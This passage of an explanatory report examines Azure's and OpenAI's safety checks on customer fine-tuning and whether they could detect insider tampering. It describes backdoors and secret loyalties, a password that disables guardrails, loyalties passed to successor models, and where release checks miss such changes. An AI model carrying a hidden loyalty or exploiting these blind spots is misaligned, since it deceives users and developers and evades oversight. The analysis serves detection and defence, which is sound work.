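# Provider safety checks on customer fine-tuning, and whether such checks could detect insider tampering

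## What is customer fine-tuning, and what would insider tampering be?

Customer fine-tuning is a service that some AI companies sell. A customer supplies examples of the answers it wants, and the company trains a version of its language model on them. This training can also make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, so providers screen the examples and test the finished model before the customer may use it. Insider tampering occurs when someone with legitimate access inside the developer alters the training of the developer's own model without authorisation, for instance so that it covertly favours one person. Both involve further training on a fairly small set of examples, so the checks built for customers might also catch an employee.

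### How a model learns to refuse, and how it forgets

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. It can then continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline them. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant, and most of its refusals come from this stage. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then rewards it for responses that human raters or other models rate highly.

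Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Customers usually buy it through a fine-tuning API. They upload a file, and the provider trains the model on its own machines. Customers can then send questions to the new model, but they don't receive its weights (the numbers that make up the model). When Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) appeared, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered customer fine-tuning or had announced it. OpenAI has since begun to phase out its service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost the ability to start new jobs on July 2, 2026, and the remaining customers lose it on January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.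 According to Tessl, a software vendor, Google and Amazon still offered managed fine-tuning in 2026, with Amazon offering it for Anthropic's Claude.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, a furniture shop fine-tunes a model on 500 of its customer-service chats, none of which have anything to do with fraud, so that it will answer briskly and in the shop's tone. Before the training, the model would have refused a request to write a text message posing as a neighbour's bank to get the neighbour's password, and perhaps offered to explain how to spot such messages. After the training, it responds to the same request with a finished message.

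That loss of refusals after fine-tuning is called safety erosion, whether or not anyone intended it. It is usually measured with a refusal benchmark, a fixed set of harmful requests scored by how often the model complies. If the model complied with 2 requests out of 100 before the shop's training and 14 afterwards, the measured erosion is 12 percentage points. The earlier version used for comparison is called the reference model.

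In experiments that Stanford HAI summarised, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer a wide range of harmful requests, including kinds the examples had not covered. The researchers concluded that the training had broadly removed the guardrails on behaviour the model already had, and had taught it nothing new. Both models they tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat, are long out of date, so the figures are historical. The interpretation still matters, because if refusals weaken that easily and broadly, their weakening might be a sensitive indicator that someone has tampered with the model.

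### The customer and the employee

A customer who uploads data is a stranger to the provider, and the provider has nearly all the control. It can read every training example, keeps the reference model, and decides whether to release the fine-tuned model.

An employee who wants to alter the developer's own model has advantages over an outsider. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, compare planting bad data in pre-training with planting it in post-training. Pre-training data comes largely from the public internet, so an outsider can plant text there but can't control whether it gets through the developer's filters or has the intended effect. Post-training data is mostly private. Outsiders can sometimes influence it, for example by gaming the thumbs-up ratings that companies collect from users, but an attacker generally needs inside access. An insider can also study the filters and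 design data to pass them, and Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than text from the web.

The insiders Banerjee and Aarne consider include recruits of foreign intelligence services and people with an ideological cause or a grievance. They are particularly worried about executives. A chief executive may be able to override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Junior researchers and engineers have less authority, but they work directly on the data and the weights, and their actions attract less notice. Banerjee and Aarne rate an insider attack as "moderately likely" and a nation-state attack as even more likely, though the categories overlap when a foreign service recruits an employee. They base these ratings on judgement and don't give probabilities.

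### What the insider might plant

The simpler possibility is a backdoor. In a standard backdoor, the attacker chooses a fixed trigger and a fixed payload in advance. The trigger is a phrase or other signal in the input, and the payload is what the model does when the trigger appears. For example, a model might write sound code unless a particular string appears in the file, in which case it inserts a security flaw.

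A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to covertly advance the interests of one person or group, called the principal in the literature, while otherwise behaving normally. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that an attacker specifies a behaviour when planting a backdoor, but a goal when planting a loyalty, leaving the model to work out which actions serve it. Suppose the principal owns a shipping company. When asked to compare freight bids, the model might slant the comparison in the owner's favour. When asked to summarise a lawsuit against the company, it might leave out the damaging part. Where the slant would be easy to spot, it might do nothing at all. The model could behave in these ways even if nobody had written any of these actions into the training data.

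*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) sorts the range of cases in between by how broad the circumstances are in which the loyalty becomes active, and by how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. A hidden behaviour's activation condition is the circumstance in which it appears, and a backdoor's trigger is a very narrow activation condition. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models in the middle of the range, which favoured one politician when a user held certain extreme views and otherwise behaved as ordinary assistants.

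Whether secret loyalties are possible yet depends on the definition, which varies between writers. Banerjee and Aarne reserve "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme on the attacker's behalf across many situations without a trigger, and they judge that current models lack the necessary awareness, intelligence and agency. Under the research agenda's wider definition, narrow loyalties already exist in the laboratory, but whether present methods can produce broad ones is an open question.

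The definition also requires intent. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was an unintended result of what the model knew about its own origins. If that is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty in the strict sense, but its behaviour suggests what one might look like from outside. Intent also helps distinguish a secret loyalty from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly without anyone intending it. Another difference is that a loyalty has a specific beneficiary. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes this as somewhat reassuring because it gives defenders something definite to look for.

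### Why anyone worries about this

The concern in its present form goes back to *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power. As Lamerton and Roger summarise it, the report treats secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions as a key risk factor for such a coup. The reasoning is that people who try to take power illegally need others to carry out their orders, and those others can refuse or reveal the plan. If AI systems come to do much of the work of governments, armies and laboratories, whoever secretly commands the systems will need far fewer willing people.

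*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how one tampered model could lead that far. In this scenario, AI systems first take over most AI research. A secretly loyal model then helps to build its successors and tampers with their training so that they share its loyalty. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next until the models are powerful enough to act on it. Forethought thinks such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI is about as good as human experts at AI research and development. It also guessed, in January 2026, that audits which only question a model and read its answers "could probably catch a secret loyalty" at that time. Lamerton and Roger's results a few months later give some reason to doubt that guess, at least for narrow loyalties.

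### How to say how good a check is

When a check scores models for suspicion, its detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Both rates depend on where the provider sets the threshold.

In an invented example, nine fine-tuned models each receive the 100 requests in a refusal benchmark. The five models from harmless fine-tuning jobs comply with 2, 4, 6, 12 and 25 of the requests. The four from harmful jobs comply with 9, 22, 35 and 60.

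| The provider flags a model that complies with at least | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 requests | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 20 requests | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 30 requests | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

No threshold catches all the harmful models and spares all the harmless ones. Researchers often use a single number to measure how well the scores separate the two groups across all thresholds, usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful model scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The harmful model with a score of 9 ranks above three of the harmless ones, the model with 22 ranks above four, and the models with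 35 and 60 rank above all five, so the AUROC is (3 + 4 + 5 + 5) / 20 = 0.85. Perfect separation gives 1, and scores that carry no information give 0.5.

A check with a respectable AUROC can still be nearly useless in practice, because AUROC does not depend on how rare harmful cases are. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 harmless jobs and 10 harmful ones and uses the threshold of 20. It will flag about 2,000 harmless models and 7 or 8 harmful ones, so fewer than one in 250 flagged models will be harmful.

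Lamerton and Roger use "detection rate" differently, to mean the share of test conversations in which an auditor gets a model to admit its loyalty or sees the loyal behaviour. Their rate describes repeated attempts on a single model. Even when it is low, an auditor can still succeed by making many attempts, provided an untampered model never shows the behaviour.

### The inference to be tested

The hope that checks on customers might expose insiders rests on three assumptions: an insider has to change a model's training to tamper with it, the change disturbs the model's safety training, and the model then refuses fewer harmful requests. If all three hold, running a refusal benchmark on the suspect model and on a reference model would reveal the tampering. Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo gives this reasoning some support, since ten examples had effects far beyond their own subject.

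It could fail because harmless training can also make a model refuse less. In the experiments described in the Stanford HAI brief, training on several popular, entirely benign datasets made the two models answer significantly more harmful requests than before, although the effect was smaller than with harmful data. A developer that treated every such drop in refusals as a sign of tampering would keep investigating its own ordinary work. It could require a larger drop before investigating, but, as in the table, it would then miss more of the harmful cases.

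A refusal benchmark could also fail to detect tampering because tampering may leave refusals intact. A secret loyalty concerns whose interests the model serves, so a model could refuse to write the fraudulent bank message and still skew the freight bids. Even an attack on the refusals themselves could go unnoticed. Forethought lists the threat of a password that switches off all of a model's guardrails, and a model with such a password would still refuse as usual on a benchmark that does not contain it. Detecting the change would require targeted elicitation, which means testing the model under the condition in which its hidden behaviour appears. If tampered models score the same as clean ones on the ordinary benchmark, the AUROC is 0.5, and no choice of threshold can separate them.

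## How do providers check a customer's fine-tuned model before release?

Providers can check a customer's job at two points. Before training, they screen the uploaded examples for prohibited content. After training, they run a release check, testing how the finished model answers to decide whether the customer may use it. Microsoft and OpenAI both describe checks like these in their documentation. For the furniture shop in the previous section, a provider running both checks would screen the 500 customer-service chats, then test the finished model before letting the shop use it.

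Data screening and tests of the finished model can each catch problems that the other misses. In experiments that Stanford HAI summarised, fine-tuning on harmless data made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse less often. Data screening could not have revealed this because the files contained nothing wrong, but a test of the finished model could. If a file contains openly harmful examples whose effect appears only in answers to questions outside the release test, data screening is more likely to find the problem.

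### A job on Azure

Customers can fine-tune OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. They start by uploading a file with one example conversation per line. Microsoft requires at least ten examples and recommends hundreds, because it considers ten too few to noticeably influence the model's answers. That is reasonable advice for teaching a model a skill, but ten harmful examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer a wide range of harmful requests.

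Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the procedure from there on, and covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as of 2025. Before training starts, Microsoft's software searches the file for four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and "hate and fairness". Content above a set severity stops the job. Suppose one of the shop's chats contains an angry customer's graphic threat against a delivery driver. The software might flag it as violence even though the employee's reply was polite. The shop would then receive a message naming the category and asking it to fix the data and try again, and would not be charged for the failed job.

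If the file passes, Microsoft trains the model using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a small number of parameters instead of rewriting all of the model's weights. LoRA usually leaves the original weights unchanged and produces a compact set of corrections to them. Microsoft therefore has both the reference model and the customer's changes to it, and is very well placed to compare the two.

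In the release check, which comes next, software holds simulated conversations with the shop's model and checks its answers for harmful content in the same four categories. Microsoft says it tests its base models the same way. If the rate of harmful content is above an acceptable level, the shop learns that it can't deploy the model and which categories were responsible. Again, it does not pay for the training.

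Microsoft does not explain who or what plays the user in these conversations. It gives more detail about a related service that customers can use to test their own applications. In that service, Microsoft uses a fine-tuned GPT-4o to send the application adversarial prompts and a second GPT-4o to label the risk in each answer on a four-step scale from very low to high. The release check may work similarly, but Microsoft does not say so.

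Customers cannot influence the thresholds. Azure customers can adjust the content filters that screen a running model's inputs and outputs, but those settings do not affect the release check. They can also pause a fine-tuning job and use the partly trained model, but only after Microsoft has completed its safety evaluations of that version.

After the job finishes, Microsoft keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. It runs the evaluation in a private workspace in the same geographical area as the customer's other Azure resources, and it does not store the training data in connection with the evaluation. This suits customers with confidential chats but would make tampering harder to investigate. If a model that passed later turned out to be harmful, an investigator could not tell from the verdict whether it had passed easily or narrowly. The investigator also could not tell from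 verdicts alone how many more harmful models a stricter threshold would have caught.

Microsoft continues to supervise fine-tuned models after release. It combines the OpenAI models on Azure with its own content filters and abuse-detection models, and its rules on prohibited uses also apply to fine-tuned models. These later controls may still catch problems that the release check missed.

The procedure may have changed little since 2025, though the evidence is second-hand. SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a set of instructions for AI assistants that appears to be a repost of Microsoft's own, still describes a data safety check and the same four categories. It adds that training examples for reinforcement fine-tuning (described below) may fail as "model reasoning extraction" if they ask the model to show its reasoning step by step. If that is accurate, Microsoft also screens for at least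 one thing unrelated to violence, sex, hate or self-harm.

### The same job at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that automated screening of a training file begins when the customer starts a job with it, not when the customer uploads it. Large files take longer to screen, and a file that has passed once can be used in further jobs without another wait. OpenAI also screens the separate file of test examples.

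OpenAI appears to tolerate some number or share of harmful examples in a fine-tuning file. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked* on OpenAI's forum, a customer quoted the company's rejection message, which lists "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" as one possible reason. Another is that the file attempts to create outputs that violate the policies, so OpenAI apparently considers what the examples would teach the model as well as what they contain.

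How much a provider can tell from the file depends on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, which the shop would use, the file contains the answers the model will be trained to imitate. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the file contains questions. The model generates several answers to each, a scoring program set up by the customer, called a grader, rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The provider can tell less from the questions alone about what the model will learn, so the test of the finished model matters more.

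That test covers 13 categories, which OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* briefly defines. Each category has its own pass threshold, and if too many of the evaluated examples in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories fell short. As at Microsoft, customers who pause a reinforcement fine-tuning job can use the partly trained model only after a safety screening.

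A model has to pass in every category, so adding categories causes more harmless models to fail, as well as more harmful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmless model has a 1 per cent chance of failing any single category, and that the categories are independent. Its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 per cent, with four categories, and 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12 per cent, with 13. Real categories overlap (a model that produces threatening hate will usually fail for ordinary hate too), so the true increase would be smaller. A provider that adds categories must still either accept more false alarms or loosen the individual thresholds.

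A customer whose model fails can try again. OpenAI suggests using the list of failed categories to decide what to retrain, and refers customers to its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, for ideas about additional training data. The shop might add examples of polite refusals and submit a new job. This helps honest customers, who often won't know what went wrong. But a model may pass after several failures and some training aimed at the failed categories, which makes the pass weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

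OpenAI's first safeguards for fine-tuning its chat models were simpler. It opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, as The Decoder's *You can now fine-tune three GPT-3.5 models, GPT-4 to follow this fall* (2023) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* describes two filters on the training data: the Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text that OpenAI also offers to developers, and a moderation system that ran on GPT-4. OpenAI said the aim was to preserve the default model's safety features through fine-tuning. The announcement mentions no test of the finished model, so the safeguards it describes could not detect safety erosion caused by harmless data. The current release check can detect such erosion, at least in the categories it covers.

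### What the checks measure

The two companies' categories overlap, but OpenAI's list is longer and covers subjects that Microsoft's does not. The table groups the categories by subject.

| Subject | Microsoft's categories | OpenAI's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | violence | violence |
| Sexual content | sexual | sexual; sexual/minors |
| Hate and threats | hate and fairness | hate; hate/threatening; harassment/threatening |
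| Self-harm | self-harm | self-harm/instructions; self-harm/intent |
| Help with illegal acts | none | illicit |
| Advice against OpenAI's policies | none | advice |
| Sensitive data | none | sensitive; highly-sensitive |
| Ideology | none | propaganda |

All of these describe content that a model might produce. A refusal benchmark measures compliance with harmful requests, which is slightly different. The two measures usually change together, because a model that stops refusing requests for violent threats will start to write violent threats, but one can change without the other.

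After training, the shop's model wrote a text message posing as a neighbour's bank, which the original model would have refused to do. A refusal benchmark with a few requests for fraud would detect the change. Microsoft's check would not, because the message falls into none of its four categories: violence, sex, hate and self-harm. OpenAI's "illicit" category comes closer, but its definition refers to advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts, and a finished fraudulent message is strictly neither. Whether OpenAI's check would count the message depends on how the company applies the definition.

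A model can also produce content classed as harmful in response to a request it had no reason to refuse. OpenAI defines its violence category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which on its face includes a stabbing in a crime novel. Its category for self-harm intent covers text in which the speaker expresses an intention to self-harm. A charity might fine-tune a model to play a distressed caller so that crisis-line volunteers can practise, and the model would produce such text whenever it played the role well. OpenAI's test might not elicit such text often, but a high score in this category would not show that the model had stopped refusing requests it used to refuse.

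Both companies describe their release checks as comparisons with a fixed threshold, and neither describes a comparison with the reference model. This difference may be the more important one for the question of tampering. Suppose a provider blocks any model that gives harmful answers to more than 8 test prompts in 100. One customer's model goes from 1 harmful answer to 7 during fine-tuning, and the provider releases it. Another customer starts from an older model, which goes from 8 to 9, and the provider blocks it even though training changed its score much less.

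This is sensible for a company deciding what to release, because the public is exposed to harmful answers whether or not fine-tuning caused them. Detecting insider tampering, however, depends on how much the model changed, and a sevenfold increase would interest an investigator. Providers could measure the change by giving the same prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning. But the documented checks produce a pass or a fail, and a model can pass even if fine-tuning has made it considerably less safe.

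### Would any category cover a hidden loyalty?

None of the 17 categories on the two lists mentions loyalty to a person or organisation, or a hidden objective. The closest is OpenAI's "propaganda" category, defined as "Praise or assistance for ideology that violates our policies." A model that praised a terrorist movement would presumably fail this check, but the definition covers only ideologies, and only those that OpenAI's policies rule out.

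The shipping owner from the previous section has no ideology to promote. The slanted freight comparison and the trimmed lawsuit summary would fall outside the definition because they would contain no praise, for a prohibited cause or anything else. A model that covertly favoured a mainstream politician would also fall outside it, unless the model used the language of a banned movement.

OpenAI's "advice" category is harder to rule out because it covers any advice or guidance that violates the company's policies. Read broadly, it might include a deliberately skewed comparison of shipping companies' bids. But a classifier that reads one answer at a time would have only a plausible recommendation to assess. To detect the skew, it would need the bids and some basis for judging which one deserved to win.

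The test would also have to include a prompt that triggers the loyalty. OpenAI and Microsoft design their tests to find harmful content in the listed categories, and a prompt meant to elicit hate is unlikely to mention freight. If the loyalty activates only under a narrow condition, the release check may never trigger it. Targeted elicitation could, but testers would have to guess the condition, and neither company describes such testing in its procedure for customers.

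Providers would find it difficult to add a loyalty category to checks like these, because customers often want a loyal model. A furniture shop may fine-tune its assistant to recommend the shop's own sofas ahead of a competitor's. This is ordinary salesmanship, and a provider that blocked it would lose much of its business. A secret loyalty differs because it is hidden from the people who rely on the model and, if an insider added it, from the developer as well. Whether a preference is authorised depends on who agreed to it, which can't be determined from the model's answers. A developer examining its own general-purpose model is better placed to judge this, since it should know whether anyone had permission to make the model favour a shipping company.

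### What outsiders cannot see

Microsoft and OpenAI publish the names of their categories and the order of events. In their guides they leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the checks:

- the prompts that they put to the finished model, and how many there are;
- the numerical thresholds, and the amount of harmful training data that they tolerate;
- the share of harmful jobs that the checks catch, and the share of harmless jobs that they block.

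There is a case for keeping the prompts and thresholds secret, because someone who knew them could train a model to behave well on exactly those prompts or to stay just below the thresholds. The case is weaker for detection rates, since a provider could publish a rate from its own trials without revealing any prompts.

The guides also don't specify how stable the checks are. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a dataset that had previously passed was now failing with identical settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. If a provider's test can change between jobs, a pass in one month and a failure in another may reflect a change in the test rather than a difference between the models. Anyone using such results to look for tampering would have to run the same version of the test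 on the suspect model and the reference model.

Evidence about the detection rate therefore has to come from researchers who submitted harmful jobs to see whether they would pass, and evidence about the false positive rate has to come from customers whose harmless jobs did not pass.

The procedures at Microsoft and OpenAI don't show how Google checks fine-tuned models. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes the steps a customer sees. The customer chooses a dataset, adds a validation dataset if desired, and starts the job. The new model then appears in a list, and its status changes to "Succeeded" when tuning finishes. This description is not evidence for or against Google running checks in the background.

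### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI's check will soon have no new models from self-serve customers to examine, because OpenAI is phasing out their access to fine-tuning and will stop accepting new jobs from them on January 6, 2027. According to OpenAI's list of deprecations, the phase-out began on May 7, 2026, for organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job. In July, OpenAI extended the restriction to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

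Many existing fine-tuned models will not last long because their base models are old. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. The same date applied to o4-mini, the only model OpenAI offered for reinforcement fine-tuning. According to a later edition of OpenAI's list, the company gave notice in October that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would shut down on January 14, 2027, along with customers' fine-tuned versions. A customer that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day could therefore use its model for about a week, unless it arranged dedicated capacity, which OpenAI says may be possible in some cases.

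OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in this notice and does not connect it with safety, so reading it as an admission that the checks had failed would be a mistake. A customer who quoted the company's email in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* speculated that OpenAI might want to save money.

By contrast, in February 2026, before OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft extended the period in which current Azure customers could fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The company's blog post on the extension, davevoutila's *Fine-tune gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini only on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), says that hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions of the two models, and that from April Microsoft would be the only provider to offer fine-tuning for them. Customers' versions of these models are now checked against Azure's four categories before release, instead of OpenAI's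 13.

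## How often does harmless fine-tuning look like tampering?

The best evidence on how often harmless jobs would fail a release check comes from researchers who fine-tuned models on harmless data and tested them before and after. Their results range from a slight improvement in safety to a near-total loss of refusals, depending on the model, the data, the training method and how the researchers scored the answers.

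### The 2023 finding

The experiments that Stanford HAI summarised come from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the share with the worst rating. Training on Alpaca raised that share from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect on both.

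By comparison, fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8 per cent. In these results, a provider could have separated the harmless jobs from the harmful ones without error by using a threshold of 50 per cent. But the results cover only a few jobs on one old model, and the harmful data was undisguised.

The erosion was also consistently worse for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other subjects, and none of these is among the four categories in Microsoft's release check. A harmless job may therefore be less likely to fail Microsoft's check than to fail a broad refusal benchmark, but only because the check doesn't test for much of the damage.

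### Why ordinary data costs refusals

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An answer that starts with "I'm sorry, but" will most likely continue as a refusal, while one that starts with "Sure, here is" will most likely give the user what they asked for. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that post-training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. In one of its experiments, a model without safety training became nearly as safe as a fully trained one when it was made more likely to open with a refusal phrase. If the paper is right, fine-tuning on 500 brisk, helpful replies could do a lot of damage to a model's safety, since every reply trains the model to open by helping. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this reliance on the first few tokens as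 a known property of current models.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for the effect inside a model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, after which it gave no harmful answers on their benchmark, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. The harmful-answer rate rose to 59.6 per cent. Inside the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher. Copying the final layer's activity at the first token from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 per cent of the original's preference for refusing. Making each answer start with a refusal phrase cut the harmful-answer rate to 2.1 per cent. In a version with only 256 examples of extra safety training, the same opening cut the rate only from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent,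 so the first words do not fully explain the harmful answers.

Another explanation is that helpfulness and compliance overlap. The furniture shop's chats train the model to do what the customer asks, and writing the fraudulent bank message is also doing what the user asks. In experiments summarised by Stanford HAI, a model answered a broad range of harmful requests after being fine-tuned on examples that had no explicitly harmful content and were meant only to make it more responsive.

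Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured this overlap using gradients. A gradient is the direction in which training on a given example would push the model's weights. The gradients for refusing harmful requests and those for solving maths problems or writing code mostly pointed in partly opposite directions, so training a model to write better code tended to weaken its refusals slightly.

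Training examples that conflict more with safety tend to do more damage, but examples with little conflict can also make a model less safe. Guo and colleagues trained the standard Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. The harmful-answer rate reached 52.7 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for 100 random examples. When they measured conflict differently, one of their three versions of Llama was less safe after training on the low-conflict examples than after training on random ones.

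The two explanations are compatible. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several competing ones, including that models revert towards their pre-trained state and that damage depends on how closely the customer's data resembles the data used for safety training. Providers can't use any of these explanations to predict which harmless files will cause trouble.

### Results on newer models

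The table shows selected results from 2026, all for harmless training data. The last three rows come from *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Harmless training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | Guo and colleagues |
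| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 9.1% | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | school maths | 1.5% | 7.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | database code | 1.5% | 28.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
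| Mistral-7B | database code | 23.6% | 34.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | school maths, LoRA | 5.1% | 6.9% | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
| Qwen-3-8B | science questions, LoRA | 6.8% | 5.7% | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
| Qwen-3-4B | school maths, LoRA | 27.0% | 8.5% | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |

The most alarming results come from training that adjusted all the weights. That training also cut Llama's score on a general-knowledge test from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent, so a customer would probably have noticed the problem. Microsoft uses LoRA, which did no harm with 100 examples, but with 5,000 it too removed many of Llama's refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) likewise reports that training Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on school maths with LoRA substantially eroded refusals, though less than training on harmful data did.

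The reported starting rates for Llama-3.1-8B are 6.2, 1.5 and 5.1 per cent. Even though Guo's and Zhang's teams took their harmful requests from the same benchmark, they used different software to judge the answers. A rate from one study therefore can't serve as the baseline for another.

Results from Vishnubhotla and colleagues give a rough false positive rate. They fine-tuned four small models on each of four tasks with checkable answers, and reported the version of each that did best at its task, which a customer would probably keep. They put 1,840 harmful requests to each of these 16 models. Eleven gave more harmful answers than the model they started from, and five gave fewer. A provider that flagged every rise in the share of harmful answers would have flagged 69 per cent of these harmless jobs, while one that flagged only rises of more than five percentage points would have flagged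 three, or 19 per cent.

Two of those three were probably artefacts. Both were Qwen models trained on multiple-choice science questions, where the correct answer is a single letter, and models trained this way tended to answer harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard 3, the classifier that scored the answers, labelled many of them unsafe, even though replying "C" to a request for a scam message gives no help with the scam. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring whether the answers are coherent before trusting a safety score.

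The results also depended on the benchmark. After training on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. An investigator using only one set could have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the training made the model safer.

### How far a score moves by chance

Training and testing both involve randomness. During training, a random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, affects details such as the order of the training examples. During testing, a setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely next one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token.

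In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how much these settings alone affect a safety score. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on versions of Alpaca and Dolly with 14,624 examples each and the safety-related questions removed. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds for five epochs, saving a copy of the model, or checkpoint, after each epoch. With the extra runs described below, this gave 150 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark covering 44 kinds of risk, and used a classifier to record whether it complied.

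Fine-tuning substantially raised the compliance rate for both models on both datasets, so the erosion did not depend on one seed, but its size was much less consistent. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four epochs with the same data and settings complied with 73 to 82 per cent of the requests, depending on the seed. Scores also varied when a single model was tested five times at a temperature of 0.7, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama criticized the user for a racist request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another.

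Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average compliance rate of the Llama models in every comparison. But the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who trained only one model might have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no discernible difference for Mistral.

The extra runs tested whether the mechanics of fine-tuning caused the erosion. Fraser and colleagues had Llama write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on those instead of the answers supplied with the datasets. Compliance was much lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and for Dolly it was only slightly above the original model's. So most of the erosion seems to come from what is new in the answers, whether content or format. This is a problem for anyone using erosion to look for tampering, because customers pay for fine-tuning to get answers the model would not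 have given.

A compliance rate is also a poor measure of how harmful the answers are. Fraser's team used a tool to score the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. Some answers that the classifier had counted as compliance were barely offensive. The Mistral models' answers became more toxic on average after training on Dolly, while the Llama models' changed less.

### Telling 4 per cent from 6

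Suppose a provider puts 330 harmful requests to a reference model and gets harmful answers to 4 per cent of them, then gets 6 per cent from the fine-tuned model. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far it would typically stray by chance, is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 330 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 330) ≈ 0.017,

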